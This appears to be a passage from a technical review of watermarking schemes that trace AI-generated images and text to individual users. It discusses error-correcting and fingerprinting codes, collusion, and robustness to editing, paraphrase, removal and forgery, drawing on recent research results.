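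A well-separated set of watermarks gives each user a guarantee that holds wherever the decoding errors fall. This is useful because real decoders are biased, and their errors might repeatedly push one user's pictures towards another's watermark.

### Using an error-correcting code instead

A provider can get this guarantee without searching by using a published error-correcting code, which is a set of strings built so that any two differ in many positions. BCH codes, named after Bose, Chaudhuri and Hocquenghem, are a standard family. Any two strings in a BCH code that corrects t errors differ in at least 2t + 1 positions, and an extra parity bit raises this minimum distance by one (*Low-Complexity Soft-Aided Error-and-Erasure Decoding for Generalized Product Codes*, 2026).

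The 63-bit BCH code with 18 information bits corrects 10 errors, so its extended 64-bit version has a distance of 22. Okayama University's *Weight Distribution* lists this (64,18) code among the extended BCH codes. It contains 2¹⁸ = 262,144 words, and any two match in at most 42 of their 64 bits, an overlap of 0.656. A-BSTA's largest overlap was 0.734, a distance of 17, with fewer than half as many watermarks. Jiang and colleagues do not include an error-correcting code in their comparison.

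Codes also scale well to many users. A-BSTA compares each candidate with the whole registry, so the time per new user rises with the number of users. If it rises in proportion, the average time per user would grow from 24 ms for the first 100,000 users to 24 seconds for the first 100 million, or about 76 years of computing in total. With a code, the provider numbers its users and computes each watermark directly from the user's number. Standard decoding algorithms can also recover the number from a string with a few errors, without comparing the string with every user's watermark.

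The provider does not need to know in advance how many users it will have. These BCH codes can be nested, so the provider can assign all 262,144 words of the small code and then continue in a larger code that contains them. The (64,30) code has more than a billion words, and any two differ in at least 14 of their 64 bits. They therefore share at most 50 bits, which is within the limit of 51.

A fixed code loses the protection that random watermarks give against a biased decoder, but the provider can restore it by drawing one secret random string and flipping every watermark in the positions where that string has a 1. This leaves the distances between watermarks unchanged and makes each user's watermark, taken alone, equally likely to be any string. A more serious drawback is that anyone who knows the code and learns one user's watermark can work out all the valid watermarks, which is not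 possible with independent random strings.

### When several users combine their copies

Distance between watermarks protects against errors in a single copy, but not against collusion, in which several users obtain the same content with different watermarks and combine their copies. Suppose the combined copy keeps one user's bit at random in each position where two users' watermarks differ. Two typical 64-bit watermarks differ in 32 positions, so the result has about 16 errors relative to each, far more than the 6 that detection tolerates. The service usually fails to detect the content at all, and the chance of tracing it to either user is about 1 in 2,000. Greater distance makes this worse because the combined copy then has more errors relative to each watermark.

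Fingerprinting codes make it possible to trace a leak even when several users combine their copies. Dan Boneh and James Shaw formalised them in the 1990s, and Gábor Tardos later found codes of nearly optimal length. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes the classic case of a film distributor that sends each reviewer a differently marked copy. If up to c reviewers mix scenes from their copies and leak the result, the code identifies at least one of them and no innocent reviewer, except with negligible probability. No code can be guaranteed to identify more than one, because the group could leak a single member's copy unchanged.

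The guarantee requires a long code. In Cohen and colleagues' version, a Tardos code for n users has 100 × c² × ln(n) × λ bits, where c is the number of colluders and λ sets the level of security. For 100,000 users, that is about 4,600 bits for two colluders and 28,800 for five, before multiplying by λ. The watermarks discussed so far hold between 64 and 256 bits.

Fingerprinting codes also assume that when all the colluders have the same bit, the combined copy keeps it. Neural decoders can violate this assumption. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined recordings whose watermarks differed in a single bit. AudioSeal returned one of the two original watermarks in 299 of 300 trials, but VoiceMark often returned neither, which means it had changed at least one bit that both copies shared.

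Across five audio systems, combining two copies with different watermarks made tracing fail in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, with little loss of sound quality. The systems' watermarks hold only 10 to 16 bits, and Liu and colleagues treated every possible string as a user, so a failed trace could name an innocent person. Rejecting results in which the decoder had low confidence does not identify the colluders, but it removed all such false identifications from three systems and most from the other two, while accepting about 95% of copies that had not been combined.

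Image watermarks fail in a similar way. In *Beyond Bit Matching*, Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026) tested nine binary watermarks of 30 to 100 bits, including HiDDeN and StegaStamp. None ever identified all five members of a group of five colluders. Identifying all five is harder than identifying one, but in a separate test with a million registered users, the 100-bit TrustMark identified only 1.3% of individual colluders. Length made a large difference. ChunkySeal, a binary watermark with 1,024 bits, identified exactly the right five people in 92.3% of cases, but its success rate fell to 0.2% with groups of ten.

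VectorMark, proposed by Nurlanov and colleagues, gives each user a direction in a 1,024-dimensional space, nearly at right angles to every other user's. If K users collude by combining their copies, the resulting direction ideally has a cosine similarity of 1/√K with each colluder's direction and near zero with other users' directions. For ten colluders, the ideal similarity is 0.316 and the measured average was 0.285, well above the threshold of 0.174 for a million users. VectorMark identified exactly the right users in 98.0% of cases with ten colluders, 52.1% with fifteen, and 0.7% with twenty.

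Much of this success comes from comparing the decoder's raw output values instead of first rounding them to bits. In a separate test on identical VectorMark images with ten colluders, comparing raw values gave 97.4% exact identification, against 62.4% after rounding. Many values decoded from a combined copy fall close to the boundary between 0 and 1, and rounding discards the evidence in them.

Cohen and colleagues proved that a fingerprinting code can work for text, but they did not test their scheme on a real model. It uses two secret keys for every position in the code, one for 0 and one for 1. For each block of text the model writes, the scheme picks a random position and marks the block with the key for the user's bit there. The detector recovers a string by checking which keys left a mark. Colluders' text contains only marks from their own keys, so this string satisfies the code's assumption,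 which image and audio decoders can violate. One block is enough to detect that the text came from the model, but tracing a user takes far more, because most positions must appear in the text and a Tardos-type code has thousands of them.

The risk of collusion depends on what a generation service produces. Two customers who enter the same prompt into an image generator normally get different pictures, so they have no matching copies to combine. The risk is greater if the service returns the same stored picture to several accounts, or makes small edits to a photo that several accounts can upload. One person with several accounts can collude alone. Collusion on text doesn't require matching copies, because people can assemble a document from passages the model wrote for each of them.

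When a company distributes marked copies of a model, customers can also collude by merging their copies. Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, note that existing model fingerprints may hold too few bits for the codes that trace colluders. They instead designed the copies so that merging them ruins the images. Merging two copies of Stable Diffusion raised the FID, a measure of image quality where lower is better, from 23 to 79.

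## How well attribution survives edits, removal and forgery

Attribution can be only as robust as the watermark it relies on. Jiang and colleagues tested attribution with three watermarking methods, HiDDeN, StegaStamp and PRC, on images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2, scaled to 128 by 128 pixels. For each generator, they trained HiDDeN and StegaStamp on 10,000 images and kept 1,000 others for testing. They tested PRC only on Stable Diffusion, because reading a PRC watermark means running the generator in reverse, which requires an open model.

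One experiment assigned watermarks to 100,000 users and embedded each watermark in 100 test images. When the images were unedited, every user's true attribution rate (TAR) was above 0.94, and fewer than 0.1% of users had a TAR below 0.98. On Midjourney and DALL-E 2 images, 85% of users had a TAR of 1, compared with 60% on Stable Diffusion images.

All these users shared the same 1,000 test pictures, so each picture was marked about 10,000 times with different strings. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the scheme works for almost any string, but weaker evidence that it works for the range of pictures real customers make.

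The average TAR stayed close to 1 as the number of users rose from 10 to a million. Watermark length mattered more. A longer watermark can distinguish more users, but HiDDeN decodes it less accurately. For the worst 1% of users, its average bitwise accuracy was 0.97 with 48 bits, 0.90 with 64 and 0.84 with 80.

### Compression, noise and blur

Jiang and colleagues then applied four common edits: JPEG compression, random noise, blurring, and changes to brightness and contrast. The average TDR and TAR stayed high as long as the edit did not seriously degrade the picture. With JPEG, both began to fall sharply when the quality factor dropped below 40 out of 100, as did the pictures' measured similarity to the originals.

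The limit of 6 misread bits helps explain why the fall is so steep, because most pictures exceed it at about the same level of compression.

Some of HiDDeN's robustness comes from adversarial training. During training, the program applied a randomly chosen edit to each marked image before the decoder read it, so the encoder and decoder learned to work despite the edits. These edits were often severe, with JPEG quality as low as 10. The test used the same four kinds of edit, so the results show how HiDDeN handles kinds of edit it was trained on. The test did not include cropping, rotation or screenshots, which are common when people repost pictures.

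The images were also small, which probably made the task harder, since a 512-pixel image has 16 times as many pixels in which to hide the same 64 bits. The generators are now several years old. Their age probably matters more for PRC, which depends on the generator itself, than for HiDDeN and StegaStamp.

### Edits by another AI model

A user can also ask an AI editor to change a picture, with an instruction such as "make the hair blond". The editor redraws the picture, which can destroy a watermark that easily survives compression. Jiang and colleagues did not test this kind of edit.

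*TRACEMARK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution after editing, with 100 users and four published watermarks. For the three watermarks that hold 100 bits, the researchers chose user strings that differed in many positions. They applied each of 90 editing instructions to 100 images and attributed each result to the user with the closest string. They used no detection threshold, so the test was more lenient than TAR.

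| Watermark | Bits | Correct user after InstructPix2Pix | Correct user after SDXL-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoSteALS | 100 | 97.5% | 24.9% |
| Robust-Wide | 64 | 91.7% | 64.8% |
| VINE-R | 100 | 52.9% | 92.2% |
| TrustMark | 100 | 49.5% | 0.9% |

With 100 users, guessing would be right 1% of the time, so TrustMark's result after SDXL-Turbo is no better than chance. The two editors changed the pictures by nearly the same amount, so the size of the change cannot explain these reversals. Wu and colleagues suggest that a watermark survives better when the editor resembles the model used in the watermarking method. RoSteALS uses a component from the same model family as InstructPix2Pix, and VINE-R's encoder is built on SDXL-Turbo. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. A provider also cannot know which editor someone will use.

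To show how much damage attribution can take, Wu and colleagues calculate a capacity margin:

M = k[1 − H(p)] − log₂ N, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here k is the watermark length, p is the fraction of bits the decoder gets wrong, and N is the number of users. Each decoded bit carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, which is 1 if the decoder is never wrong and 0 if it guesses at random. Identifying one of N users takes log₂ N bits. A negative margin means the decoded string contains too little information to identify users reliably.

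The table applies the formula to a 64-bit watermark. The last column, calculated from the binomial distribution, shows the share of pictures that would still match the right user in at least 58 positions, the default threshold.

| Bits misread | Margin, 100,000 users | Margin, 100 million users | Pictures that pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +29 bits | +19 bits | 96% |
| 10% | +17 bits | +7 bits | 54% |
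| 20% | +1 bit | −9 bits | 2% |

A picture with 10% errors still contains more than enough information to identify one user among 100,000, yet almost half of such pictures fail the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 51 matches would let through about 60% of pictures with 20% errors, but it would put innocent people at risk. About 9% of ordinary photographs would match one of the 100,000 users, even if the decoder's output on them were perfectly random.

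The margin is only a rough guide because it treats bit errors as independent and uses their average rate. When another editor, sd-turbo, altered the images, RoSteALS had a negative margin for 100 users but still identified 43.6% of them correctly. As with unedited images, the errors may be concentrated in some of the images.

Wu and colleagues' own system, also called TRACEMARK, learns to watermark pictures so that the user can still be identified after an edit. During training, it edits marked pictures with InstructPix2Pix and adjusts the watermark based on which users it then fails to identify. In a controlled comparison on three editing instructions, this training raised attribution accuracy after InstructPix2Pix edits from 42% to 92%. With 500 users, accuracy averaged 87.5% across four face-editing instructions.

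The system is far from a working service. The test pictures came from the training set, so its performance on new pictures is unknown. Each instruction needs its own model, which took about 4.5 hours to train on six high-end graphics processors, and adding users means retraining. When Wu and colleagues gave eight of the models other instructions, accuracy averaged 63.5% and ranged from 12% to 97.5%. The system also attributes unmarked pictures to users unless the provider adds a rule for rejecting such pictures.

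Image size may matter more than this special training. The main comparison tested every watermark at 256 pixels, the size TRACEMARK works at, but VINE-R and Robust-Wide were designed for 512. When Wu and colleagues tested those two at 512 pixels on four of the instructions, each identified at least 95% of users after every editor in that test. VINE-R's average identification rate on the three editing set-ups that TRACEMARK had not trained on rose from 6% to nearly 100%. Some of the gain may come from gentler editing, since the editors changed the larger pictures 15% to 36% less. RoSteALS and TrustMark barely improved at 512 pixels on those three set-ups.

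### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to avoid being traced can try to remove the watermark. If they have the decoder, attribution fails. Jiang and colleagues report that TDR and TAR can then fall to 0 with no loss of image quality.

They also tested an attacker who could only submit pictures to the detector and see the result. The attack they used always evades detection, so they measured how much it damaged the picture. With HiDDeN, an older watermark, the damage was substantial even when the attacker could make many queries. They call this good robustness, but elsewhere they concede that existing watermarks are not robust against an attacker with many queries. Wu and colleagues also cite later research in which attackers removed watermarks without access to the decoder. The HiDDeN test is therefore weak grounds for confidence.

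A provider can make removal harder by keeping the decoder private and limiting queries to it. This conflicts with a public checker, which lets anyone test whether a picture still carries a mark.

### Text

Text has less room for a watermark than an image, and a paraphrase can replace most of the words that carry it. Jiang and colleagues tested the Adversarial Watermarking Transformer, a neural network that hides bits in a finished text through small changes to its wording. They put 64 bits in passages of about 250 words and lowered the threshold to 0.85, which tolerates 9 wrong bits. After paraphrasing, the average TDR and TAR were nearly 0. Attribution improved when they retrained the decoder on paraphrased text, but the decoder had again been trained on the kind of edit used in the test.

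Newer methods mark text as the language model writes it, by nudging its choice of each token (a word or part of a word). *WEAVEMARK* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) spreads an error-correcting code over the whole text, so each token carries evidence about several bits. The paper counts a success only if the decoder recovers the entire message. The table gives its results for 200-token texts.

| Edit | 16-bit message | 32-bit message |
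|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 89.8% |
| Synonyms for 10% of tokens | 86.0% | 32.1% |
| Synonyms for 20% of tokens | 44.2% | 2.7% |
| Paraphrase of wording and order | 49.0% | not reported |
| Translation into French and back | 36.6% | not reported |

The 16-bit results are good for such short texts, but 16 bits allow only 65,536 messages, too few for the 100,000 users in the image experiments. A service with 100 million users needs at least 27 bits, and at 32 bits most attempts to recover the message fail after light editing.

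If a provider assigns every possible message to a user, any text will decode to some user's message, even if it has no watermark. The provider therefore needs a separate test for whether a watermark is present. Park and colleagues include one, set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. Accommodating this test reduced recovery of 32-bit messages from unedited text to 71.2%. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable for a first screening, but it is far too high for naming users.

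*HiMark* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 90.01% accuracy for 32 bits in 300 tokens after a mild paraphrase. This appears to be the share of individual bits that the decoder read correctly, so it is not comparable with WeaveMark's figures. If errors were independent, 90% accuracy per bit would recover only about 3% of 32-bit messages in full. A provider could still look for the user whose message is closest to the decoded one, but the 32 bits would carry only about 0.4 bits more information than is needed to tell 100,000 users apart.

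Both papers also compare their methods with an earlier one, BiMark, but their results for it differ widely. Zhu and colleagues found that BiMark read 52% of bits correctly after their mild paraphrase, which is close to guessing. Park and colleagues found 82% after a stronger paraphrase by the same program. Their messages were shorter, at 16 bits, but so were their texts. This suggests that the test set-up has a large effect, and HiMark's lead needs confirmation by other researchers.

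An earlier comparison by Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, was much less encouraging. They tested seven methods, including BiMark and their own, with 32 bits in 250 to 350 tokens and each method set to have little effect on writing quality. With 10% of the words changed, almost no message survived intact. After GPT-5-mini paraphrased the text, every method read about half the bits correctly, which is what guessing would achieve. They conclude that robust watermarking of this kind is "still an open problem". The comparison predates WeaveMark and HiMark, but neither has been shown to reliably trace one user among millions after a capable model has rewritten a short text.

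### Forgery

Forgery means putting a user's watermark on content that the user did not make. Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *MetaSeal* that forgery is worse than removal because it blames the wrong source instead of only hiding the real one. In a per-user scheme, the wrong source could be an innocent customer. A stricter threshold reduces the accidental matches discussed earlier, but it offers little protection against a good copy of a real watermark.

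Jiang and colleagues consider forgery a small threat. They acknowledge that it is easy for someone with full access to the watermarking system, but consider such access impractical. Without it, they argue, forgery is hard because the attacker does not know the victim's watermark. They tested one published forgery method against Stable Signature, WAM and PRC, using 1,000 unwatermarked photographs, and none of the forgeries passed as watermarked. Bitwise accuracy, reported for two of the three watermarking methods, was 0.46 and 0.48, no better than chance.

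This is limited evidence. The same forgery method works against several other watermarks, including Tree-Ring, so success depends heavily on the choice of watermark. The test also left out HiDDeN and StegaStamp, which Jiang and colleagues used for most of their attribution experiments. An attacker may not need to know the victim's bits, since copying the mark without reading it would be enough. Per-user watermarks may make this easier, because every picture a user publishes carries the same string. Dismissing full access also overlooks the provider's staff, some of whom might be able to mark any picture with any customer's string.

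For text, Zhu and colleagues generated passages with the wrong secret key and found that the right key decoded them at chance, with 50.63% of bits correct. This rules out forgery with a made-up key, the crudest kind, but the experiment did not test an attacker who learns from the victim's real texts.

Zhou and colleagues describe a trade-off that affects any scheme of this kind. A watermark that can survive more damage also lets more altered pictures pass as genuine, which makes forgery easier. With 64 bits and 6 tolerated errors, for example, about 83 million different strings count as a match for any one user.

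Their response is to tie the watermark to the picture's content:

1. A captioning model writes a short description of the picture.
2. The provider signs the description with a private key. The result is a digital signature, a 512-bit code that only the holder of that key can produce.
3. A neural network hides the description and signature in the picture as a faint QR code.
4. To check a picture, anyone with the extraction program recovers the QR code and verifies the signature with the matching public key.

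If a forger copies the QR code to an unrelated picture, the signature is still valid but the description no longer fits, and the forger cannot sign a new description without the private key. The protection therefore depends on how specific the description is. A vague caption such as "a man at a podium" would fit many pictures, so the same code could pass on any of them.

A signature also tolerates fewer errors than a nearest-match search. The QR code's error correction can repair some damage, but after that every bit must be right for the signature to verify. In tests on unedited 512-pixel images, MetaSeal recovered the QR code perfectly. Zhou and colleagues claim robustness to ordinary changes such as compression only "to a certain extent".

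MetaSeal proves which key signed a picture. The key would normally identify the provider or an artist, so to trace users, a provider would have to add an account identifier to the signed text. The accused user could then check the signature independently, which is impossible when only the provider can read the watermark. Anyone else could check it too, so the identifier would have to be a code that only the provider can link to a name.
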